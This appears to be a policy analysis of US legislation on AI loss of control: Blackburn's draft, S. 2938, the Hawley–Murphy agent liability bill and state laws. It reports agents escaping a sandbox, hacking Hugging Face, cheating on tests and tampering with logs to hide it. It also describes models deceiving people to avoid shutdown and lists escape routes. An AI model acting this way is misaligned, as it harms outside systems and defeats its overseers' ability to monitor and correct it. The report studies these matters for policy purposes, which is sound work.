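Of these titles, a misaligned model could trigger only I, VI and VII. Title I would protect a chatbot's users. If a misaligned chatbot talked a customer into emptying his bank account, his state's attorney general could sue the developer, provided the harm was reasonably foreseeable. But Title I would not apply if an AI agent copied itself onto the servers of a hospital that had never used it. Title VII would work much like the AI LEAD Act, so it would apply only after someone had been harmed. Title VI is the only one that mentions loss of control and would have anyone look for it in advance.

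Blackburn changed some of the bills she borrowed. Hawley and Warner's layoffs bill has no penalty and counts only layoffs "substantially due" to AI. Title II counts those due to AI "in whole or in part", includes cancelled contracts with freelancers, and adds a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, which any person could go to court to enforce. Title VII slightly narrows the AI LEAD Act's definition of AI. The Act covers software working towards "human- or machine-defined objectives", but Blackburn's draft uses the definition in a 2020 law, which refers only to human-defined ones. A court would probably not excuse a developer on that ground, but the omission is odd because other parts of the draft address machines pursuing their own goals.

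Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, found that Blackburn's draft reproduced the GUARD Act nearly word for word. The draft used the bill's October 2025 text, which included $100,000 fines. The Judiciary Committee rewrote that text six weeks after Blackburn published her draft.

### Title VI beside S. 2938

Blackburn copied the evaluation bill more faithfully than the layoffs bill. A line-by-line comparison of Title VI (sections 601 to 603) with S. 2938 shows very few differences.

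| Provision | S. 2938 | Title VI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement of risks and purposes | Included | Cut |
| Definition of artificial intelligence | Its own | Borrowed from the 2020 law, with much the same meaning |
| The other 14 definitions, including loss of control, scheming and superintelligence | Included | Same |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a change | Same |
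| Developers' duties | Take part, hand over materials on request, and release no model otherwise | Same |
| Fine | At least $1 million a day | Same |
| Programme activities | Eight, including options for nationalisation | Same |
| Plan for permanent oversight | Due 360 days after enactment | Same |
| End of programme | Seven years after enactment | Same |
| Start of developers' duties | On enactment | 180 days after enactment |

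The opening statement limited the programme's purpose to giving Congress the evidence it needs for oversight. Developers must hand over whatever is "necessary to carry out the program", so a company fighting an excessive request could have cited that purpose in court.

Title VI also has a new heading, "Risk-Based Framework for AI Systems", which fits poorly because the trigger is still computing power alone. Manatt's note describes a programme that applies when regulators judge that a system has crossed a threshold of capability, scale or risk, but Title VI would give the Secretary of Energy no such discretion.

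The later start date comes from a clause on the draft's last page, which delays the whole Act by 180 days except where the Act provides otherwise. The delay fixes a problem in S. 2938, whose ban on releasing models could begin up to 90 days before the programme existed. It also creates two new problems, which look like accidents of pasting one bill into another. The Secretary must set up the programme within 90 days of enactment, but that instruction might not take effect until day 180. The deadline for the plan has also not moved, so the department could have as little as 180 days of compulsory cooperation before it had to recommend a permanent regulator, compared with 270 under S. 2938.

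The draft inherits the other weaknesses. A chatbot's rudeness would still count as a loss-of-control scenario, a model could fail every test and still be sold, and a company could use a dangerous model internally without telling anyone.

One advantage of combining the bills is that, with Titles VI and VII in the same Act, a developer that released a model without taking part in the programme would face both the daily fine and a weaker defence against claims from anyone the model hurt.

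### How Blackburn presented the programme

The December announcement does not mention the evaluation programme or any of the other three sections on advanced models. Under "Protecting Communities" it lists only reports on layoffs and the cost of data centres.

By March the programme was on the list. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second announcement from her office, puts it third and last under "Protecting Communities", after layoffs and data centres. The single sentence about it names "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". In that respect Blackburn was more open than Hawley and Blumenthal, whose announcement of S. 2938 left out loss of control. But her announcement describes only a programme that tests systems and collects data, which sounds voluntary. Developers must in fact take part and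 may not release a model otherwise, according to the March edition of the section-by-section summary. Neither document mentions superintelligence or nationalisation.

Many readers thought the draft was about issues other than loss of control. Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, written for privacy professionals, described it as focused primarily on children's online safety and copyright. That description is fair by the number of titles or pages.

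Her supporters mostly read it the same way. The December announcement included endorsements from Steve Bannon and from Mike Davis, who runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group. Bannon praised a standard that would stop "tech bros" from getting rich by exploiting Americans. Davis called the Act "a major MAGA victory" for the four Cs. Neither mentioned AI escaping human control.

In April, Blackburn's office published 23 endorsements in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Ten came from groups representing songwriters, authors, film studios, news publishers and other copyright owners. Davis's statement was unchanged from December, before the bill's text was available, and still praised the Act for overriding state laws.

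Only one of the 23, Daniel Colson, executive director of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, mentioned superintelligence or loss of control. He wrote that recent breakthroughs and investment had opened possible routes to AI far beyond human abilities, and he credited Blackburn with seeing an urgent need for the Department of Energy to test for strategic risks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI came closest, calling the provisions on model evaluation a strong starting point for negotiation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had defended S. 2938 by pointing to the companies' own talk of machines surpassing people, wrote this time about families and workers.

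An omnibus can win support from groups that care about only some of its provisions. The Nashville Songwriters Association, for example, can back the bill because it protects songs, without taking a position on AI scheming. But few of these groups would have much reason to object if negotiators dropped Title VI in exchange for a stronger copyright clause.

### The Foundation for American Innovation's objections

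The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* (2026) on the day the draft came out. The most detailed attack on Title VI came three weeks later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). This second think tank, where Dean Ball had criticised S. 2938 as a veto point, agrees that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models, but objects to who would do the testing, who would pay and what companies would have to hand over.

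The foundation's first complaint is that the draft would duplicate work by writing CAISI into law and then setting up a separate testing programme in the Department of Energy. It argues that CAISI is the natural place for the work because it already has relationships with the developers and the national laboratories.

Blackburn's December summary suggests a partial answer. It gave unclassified testing to the institute at NIST, while Title VI calls for classified testing, which suits a department that runs nuclear weapons laboratories. The two bodies could divide the work on those lines, although the March draft does not explain how. Merging them would be simplest, but it would not satisfy the foundation if the new body kept the power to compel companies. The foundation holds that the creation of CAISI settled the debate in favour of voluntary testing, and it wants Congress to strengthen that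 arrangement. Voluntary testing works as long as every developer volunteers, but a company rushing to release a model with worrying results has the strongest reason not to.

The complaint about money is harder to answer, because Title VI gives the department 90 days to build the programme and no new funds. Congress often creates a programme in one law and funds it in another, so the money could still come. But hiring people who can test frontier models is expensive, and without funding the department might test very little.

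The foundation's strongest objection concerns security. A model's weights can represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive, and foreign governments would like to have them. The foundation lists past breaches at the department: 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, a Russian breach of its business networks in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, and a July 2025 breach of the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

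The department's copy of a model would add to the risk of theft even if the department guarded it better than the developer did, because the developer would still have its own copy. The foundation concedes that companies' security sometimes falls short. Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model from its developer in a given year and an independent 3 per cent chance of stealing it from the department. The chance that they succeed at least once is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 7.9 per cent. The department might also hold several companies' models, so one breach could expose all of them.

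A better reply is that section 602 lists weights among the things a request "may include", so the Secretary could leave them with the company and send testers there. Testers do benefit from access to the weights, because retraining a model to bring out abilities it has been hiding is one of the better ways to catch scheming, but they could do this on the developer's own computers. The breaches on the foundation's list are also weak evidence about the security of the isolated networks where the government keeps its most secret work. By the foundation's own account, the SolarWinds breach reached business networks.

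Title VI, however, does not limit where the weights may go, who may copy them or when the department must delete them. A committee could add those rules in a paragraph. Without them, the objection stands that a bill meant to reduce the danger from advanced AI would make the models easier to steal.

The foundation accuses the draft of directing the department to study a government takeover of AI laboratories. That is close to the text, which repeats S. 2938's instruction to draw up options, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The wording leaves it unclear whether officials would start work at once or wait until superintelligence looked likely, but in either case they could only propose options. People who expect superintelligence soon have reason to want those options written down beforehand, though anyone who considers it a fantasy should expect the clause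 to do nothing. The clause was still a political liability because it gave opponents an easy way to attack a bill that bore a Republican president's name.

The rest of the critique shows how Title VI could lose support because of other parts of the bill. The foundation directed some of its harshest criticism at Title XV, which would treat any AI output that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted work as infringement. It argued that every output of a language model derives from its training data in some sense, so the clause would make virtually every major model illegal. A developer that could accept government testing would still have to oppose a bill containing that clause. The foundation did like some parts, including the legal status for CAISI and a Title VII rule requiring foreign AI developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can be served with a lawsuit.

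### A draft without a sponsor

Blackburn said in December 2025 that she looked forward to introducing the Act in the new year. In late April 2026 her office was still calling it a discussion draft. The bill, including the duty and heavy fine in Title VI, appears never to have been formally introduced or given a bill number. Roll Call noted that several committees could have claimed the bill, and Manatt judged that it was unlikely to advance as it stood, though parts of it might return in narrower bills.

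The draft also needed support from Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman whose moratorium Blackburn had defeated. Her office gave him a copy before the release, according to Axios, but his position was unclear. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by September, separate bipartisan Senate talks were the most likely route to AI legislation that year. Those talks soon stalled. On 30 September, Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill on the Senate floor that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) described this as reviving their old quarrel over AI. Since he blocked that bill, he was unlikely to accept her 291-page draft.

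In November 2026 Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee. She takes office in January 2027 and must resign from the Senate to do so, as the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026) noted. Skinner's *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026) reports that either she or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will appoint her successor, depending on when she resigns, and that the appointee will serve until the election of November 2028. John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Skinner that Blackburn would probably look for someone loyal to her with similar views. Such an appointee might take up the draft but, as a new senator, would have little power to advance it.

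Hawley and Blumenthal can reintroduce S. 2938 in the next Congress, so the text of Title VI does not depend on Blackburn. Her departure could hurt S. 2938 more than the omnibus draft, because as of June 2026 she was the bill's only co-sponsor on the Commerce Committee, which would probably receive it again.

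## July to December 2026: rogue agents and the turn to criminal liability

By the summer of 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal's loss-of-control text had stalled in both S. 2938, which the Commerce Committee had not voted on, and Blackburn's draft, which she had not introduced. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being told to. The incident gave Hawley a new argument for S. 2938 and led him to a different kind of bill, one that would let the government prosecute companies whose agents hack other people's computers.

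### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a sandbox and exploited numerous vulnerabilities at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The sandbox was supposed to seal them off from outside computers.

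Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the incident, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests, and they spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal. In its August report, METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

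The episode fits the European definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents while it lasted. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI evidently regained control without extreme cost. It would count as loss of control under S. 2938 on several grounds, because the agents broke their operators' rules, went beyond their intended scope and tried to subvert oversight. Hiding the cheating would also count as scheming under the bill.

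The evidence is better than what legislators had before, because in July the agents attacked a real company that had no part in the test. Uuk and colleagues had found that none of the earlier studies scored high on how well their results would carry over to real use.

According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. By the end of September, the companies had disclosed multiple hacks by their frontier models, including hacks of government websites, Roll Call reported. Other members of Congress responded with bills on emergency shutdown (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026) and on security standards for agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*,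 2026).

### Two letters, a hoax and an accord

Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September with a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He called the company's conduct "reckless" and accused it of leaving important details out of its technical report on the break-in and giving the outside investigators too little information about the circumstances of the attack. He asked for internal communications, technical records and the reasoning behind OpenAI's leaders' decisions by 1 October.

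The letter also covered what Hawley called "growing allegations of the existential risk" of new AI products. He cited warnings from that week, which *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hawley then asked what would happen if agents hacked banks or utilities. He ended by asking Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", although nobody could be held liable after the human extinction Hubinger was discussing.

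An OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko that the incident was a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI across the industry. The spokesperson said the company had investigated it extensively and was strengthening its security and alignment practices.

In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do to the country's cyber infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." A year earlier, the bill's announcement had emphasised workers and national security and had not mentioned loss of control. The July incident made loss of control easier to raise in public, but the senators presented it as a danger to computer networks, not to humanity.

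The letter made a sound case for testing by someone other than the developer, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation, built the sandbox and failed to contain its agents. But S. 2938 would not have prevented the break-in, since its ban does not apply to internal testing.

A quick vote was also unlikely. Solender reported that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. Johnson warned against rules that would "smother American innovation". In a Truth Social post on 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and wrote that China would do nothing to stand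 in AI's way.

Trump's question about motives deserves an answer, because established companies sometimes do ask for rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Hawley shares the suspicion, but he concludes that the companies should not write the rules, while Trump concludes that the danger is invented. OpenAI had itself disclosed that its agents escaped, and neither conclusion changes that.

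On 29 September, Trump and Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors at the White House, and the executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord made each company responsible for developing its technology safely, laid out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt, and set up a voluntary testing regime. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. The accord ranks below a duty on this report's scale, and it does not bind developers that declined to sign.

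The same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It sought an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Also that day, Hawley announced that he would introduce legislation on liability for AI agents.

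### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley held his hearing the next day in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs, which mainly handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses, and Altman is not among them. Hawley said at the hearing that Altman had declined to come. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

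Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, described scheming much as S. 2938 does. He told senators that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and that capable, misaligned agents could later hide their aims to avoid being caught or shut down. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers had observed an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. He said developers could train other models to translate, but he considered that solution brittle.

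Hobbhahn's main proposal was to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers get the same access as employees and test for misalignment throughout development and internal use. He also wanted monitoring and control mechanisms, and rules to preserve a model's written reasoning in human-readable form. These measures would apply inside the company before an accident, which would fill the gap in S. 2938 that a MIRI writer had complained about in 2025.

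Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, worried about what the agents would build. AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, he said, and future swarms could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted Congress to make developers share their incident logs with third parties and disclose how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research. He also suggested limiting the resources developers put into automating AI research, which might also slow China's progress. He put the chance of fully automating that research by the end of 2028 at 50 per cent, according to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, in the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media.

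Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described a different kind of case, in which an attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system steered the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and tried more than 2,800 logins. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI makes familiar attacks faster and easier, and that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks. This was misuse, since the system did what its user wanted. Better passwords would help against both human attackers and rogue AI systems, but testing the system for scheming would not have prevented this attempt.

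Hawley repeatedly raised the question of who should be held responsible. He listed recent targets of the cyberattacks, including the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents, arguing that if a recklessly made product crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, its makers should be responsible. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reported that he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about the cyberattacks. He also attacked the companies for seeking an exemption from antitrust law, and said that executives admit their product is out of control and then immediately deny responsibility for it.

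That complaint combines the researchers' warning with Hawley's populism. He believed the companies' statements about losing control and treated them as an admission of fault. He did not address the witnesses' further point that the companies may not know how to keep control even if they try. Fear of a lawsuit can make a company do what it already knows how to do, but Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo were describing a problem that nobody has solved.

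Most of the other Republicans talked about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if America did. Rick Scott of Florida told the hearing that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children, and options for sharing information and reporting incidents. Her questions were closer to the witnesses' proposals than to Hawley's.

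Democrats leaned towards mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought voluntary commitments would not be enough and worried that companies never publicly report many incidents. Gallego asked whether a government that restricts the internet so tightly would really let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. Gary Peters of Michigan was less sure, and described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Blumenthal urged his colleagues to support S. 2938. The hearing left Hawley with two bills in response to the same incident, an older one that would study systems in advance and a newer one that would punish companies afterwards.

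### Why the hacking law fits badly

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in the 1980s. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors must show that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally and was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorized.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at the hearing replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the summer's incidents. The result, he said, would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

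The substitution works because it supplies criminal intent. An employee who breaks into a server intends to do so, and courts can generally hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job for its benefit. When an agent breaks in, the prosecutor has no guilty mind to attach to the act. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent does not necessarily act with malice and may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope.

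Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge over such hacks under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth escape, he argued in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), companies know what their agents can do. His argument is strong on carelessness but weaker on the CFAA as it stands, because knowing that an agent might break into something is different from knowing that it is breaking into Hugging Face without permission.

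Victims also have difficulty suing, because the CFAA allows civil claims but expressly excludes those for the negligent design of software. Ohm thought state negligence and product liability law might help, along with the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, but he preferred a clear statute to years of confusing court decisions.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

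Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA so that operators and developers of AI agents could face criminal and civil liability for hacking. An operator is whoever puts the agent to work, so a developer testing its own agent, as OpenAI was, would presumably be both.

The developer rule, as 葉 summarises it, requires that the company failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and that it knew or should have known its agent was capable of hacking. Hawley had outlined the bill two days before the announcement, and Roll Call described the standard in that outline as "reckless design". The two standards differ because a reckless company sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, whereas a company that "should have known" may never have noticed the risk.

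The accounts of the operator rule also differ. According to Roll Call, users would be liable for reckless deployment, while according to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss. An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so the rule most likely means that the operator must knowingly run the agent and recklessly disregard the damage it might do. If the operator instead had to know what the agent would do, the rule would seldom apply to a runaway agent, because operators usually don't foresee what such an agent will do.

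The table applies the possible standards to a company whose agent escapes during a test. It shows how much depends on a few words.

| Standard | What the other side must prove about the company | First escape | Second escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the break-in | Fails | Fails |
| Knowledge | It knew the break-in would happen | Fails | Probably fails |
| Recklessness | It saw a serious risk and ran it anyway | Arguable | Likely to succeed |
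| Negligence | A reasonable company would have prevented it | Arguable | Likely to succeed |
| Strict liability | Only that its agent caused the harm | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Under the "should have known" version, there would rarely be doubt about what a frontier developer knew, because a company running a cybersecurity evaluation is measuring its agents' ability to hack. The parties would argue about whether the sandbox was good enough by the standards of the day, whether anyone was watching, and how quickly someone intervened. A jury would have little to compare these safeguards with, since there are few settled standards for containing thousands of cooperating agents.

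The wording also affects how much companies would test. Under a pure recklessness rule, a developer that never measured its agents' hacking ability could say that it had not seen the risk. A "should have known" standard removes that excuse. But criminal law seldom punishes people for what they failed to notice, and a court might read a stricter mental-state requirement into the statute.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general would enforce the Act against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the hacking offences. State attorneys general do not normally bring federal prosecutions, so they would more likely bring civil suits. Murphy emphasised prison. In the headline of his news release, listed by Targeted News Service, he promised to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time", and he argued that executives could go to jail if their products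 did damage. To imprison an executive, prosecutors would have to show what that person knew or ignored. Hawley's GUARD Act also contains criminal offences, but they are punishable only by fines.

The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the company could not pay damages, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem that weakens the AI LEAD Act. It might be enough to make the executive delay a risky test until engineers had rechecked the sandbox.

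### What the Act keeps of the warning

Of the populist sponsors' bills, this one comes closest to imposing consequences when an agent acts on its own. A developer could be liable even if no person ordered the attack, lied about it or involved a child. The developer rule passes the second step of the sorting test because an honest company could break it. The first step is less clear because hacking triggers the rule whether the agent acted unprompted or on a criminal's orders. The rule therefore belongs partly under frontier misalignment and partly under misuse and security.

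Four cases show where its reach differs from that of S. 2938.

| What happens | AI Agent Accountability Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under internal test breaks into another company's servers | Developer liable if its safeguards were unreasonable and it knew or should have known the agent could hack | A loss-of-control scenario, with no liability for the damage |
| An agent tries to break out, but the sandbox holds | Probably no liability, because nobody at the company attempted a crime | Counts as an attempted incident |
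| An agent switches off monitoring on its developer's own servers | Probably no liability, because no outsider's computer is involved | A loss-of-control scenario, and scheming if the agent hides it |
| A thief tells an agent to break into an online shop | Thief liable as operator, developer possibly liable | Counts if the agent breaks its designers' rules by obeying |

The Act is stronger on internal testing in one respect. The CFAA protects the computer that someone breaks into, so it should not matter whether the developer had released the agent or how much computing power went into training it, whereas S. 2938 applies only above its compute threshold. A company that had never sold or distributed its agent could use that as a defence to a lawsuit under the AI LEAD Act, but not to a prosecution under the Hawley–Murphy bill.

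S. 2938 covers more of what happens inside the laboratory than the Act does in the two middle cases of the table. A model that disables its own monitoring has not hacked anyone, but it may be the clearest warning a developer will get. In July, the agents spent days concealing their cheating before they touched Hugging Face. If OpenAI had caught them during those days, prosecutors would have had nothing to charge under the Act, but S. 2938 would at least have let the Department of Energy ask about the incident.

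An agent can also escape control without hacking. It might persuade a technician to give it a password, buy computing power with money it has earned, or mislead the engineers who rely on it to write the next model's code. Some of these acts would be crimes if a person did them, but not necessarily under a hacking law. Kokotajlo fears that companies will put AI in charge of building AI until nobody is supervising, which would involve no unauthorised access.

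The Act could also make incidents harder to learn about. Much of what the public knows about the summer's break-ins comes from the companies' disclosures and from investigators they let in. If a disclosure may serve as a confession, company lawyers will want to disclose less. Ohm told the hearing that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or when an adversary uses them, and the summaries of the Act mention no duty to report either. Moody's interest in incident reporting pointed to a sensible addition, a lighter penalty for companies that promptly report an escape.

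### The case for strict liability

Ohm recommended that Congress make developers and deployers strictly liable when an agent's cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury, and Liu reports that he extended this to damage to critical infrastructure. He also proposed giving consumers a new right to sue under the CFAA over agents' attacks.

The usual argument for strict liability fits this case well. A hospital whose systems went down would find it very hard to prove that a laboratory's sandbox was badly designed, because the evidence is inside the laboratory. The laboratory chose to run the test, gains from it and can best judge whether another safeguard is worth buying. If it must pay for every escape, it has a reason to buy that safeguard even when no court would have found its absence unreasonable. It also has a reason to cancel a test it cannot make safe, which a negligence rule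 does not always provide.

The main argument against strict liability is that a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one. Some developers might respond by running fewer dangerous-capability tests, which show what an agent can do before customers get it. Ohm's rule partly answers this objection because it would apply only to the gravest harms and require only compensation. Imprisoning an executive without proof of fault would be much harder to defend.

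Strict liability would not have changed the outcome of the July incident much, because the incident compromised Hugging Face's data security but killed no one. Like every remedy that starts with an injury, it also has the weakness of applying only after the harm is done. Bailey separately questioned whether to amend the CFAA at all, because such laws are supposed to be technology neutral and a special rule for AI agents would not be. Congress could address his objection by writing the rule to cover any autonomous software, but it would then have to explain how a rogue agent differs from a 1990s-style computer worm.

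### October to December 2026

Early accounts differed on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill had been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the senators as having introduced it, but their news releases used "announced", and LaCasse wrote on 2 October of plans to introduce it. A bill that amends the CFAA would normally go to the Judiciary Committee, on which Hawley sits and which had approved the GUARD Act unanimously in April. That is a more favorable committee for the bill than Commerce, where S. 2938 has waited since September 2025.

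Neither bill had much time left to pass. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a narrower proposal for a kill switch, had already predicted that a broad AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). The AI Agent Accountability Act appears not to have reached a committee vote by early December, and no revised text of S. 2938 appears to have followed the September letter. In the House, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed a bill that would help third parties sue developers.

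On 16 November, before Congress had acted, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state's theory resembles the "should have known" standard in Hawley and Murphy's bill, so the case may show whether existing law can already achieve some of what the bill intends.

In early October the sponsors were still pressing for action in the current Congress rather than setting out plans for the next. Both bills will die when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass. Hawley, Blumenthal and Murphy will keep their seats, unlike Blackburn and Durbin. Democrats won both chambers in November, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), so Hawley will lose the power to call hearings and his Democratic partners will be in the majority. Trump can still veto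 whatever Congress passes.

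## How other sponsors' bills treat the same risk

Critics can fairly accuse populist sponsors of weakening the warning about loss of control only if other lawmakers have preserved it better. Since 2025, mainstream Democrats and Republicans, the independent senator Bernie Sanders and two state legislatures have tried to write the same risk into law, but only the two states have succeeded. The sorting method also works on these bills.

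### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The statute lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the possible causes of such an incident.

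California also requires the framework to cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. S. 2938 has no such requirement. Neither measure limits how much risk a company may accept. California leaves that decision to each company, so a developer could comply by publishing a permissive framework and following it.

SB 53 does not define loss of control. It requires developers to report some kinds of deception and a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but it exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its July 2026 evaluation to measure hacking, so the exemption would probably not cover the agents that hid their cheating from the company's engineers.

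New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its definitions largely follow California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

California had first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state proposals relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over that bill. The CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The laws this consensus has produced leave the hardest decisions to the companies.

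### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The text has a drafting date of 13 July, so the sponsors probably wrote it before they knew about the break-in. Lieu described the danger much as researchers do, warning in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that powerful systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention".

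The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples:

- acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting;
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
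- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Much of this resembles S. 2938, which had been public for ten months, and Lieu's drafters may well have borrowed from it. Their version is better because it is limited to high-stakes settings. It would exclude the bookshop chatbot that wrote an obscene limerick about the owner but still cover the server model that switched off the record of its own actions. Like S. 2938, though, it might also count a model as out of control for refusing to help a bank's managers launder money, since the model would be disobeying its operator in a high-stakes setting.

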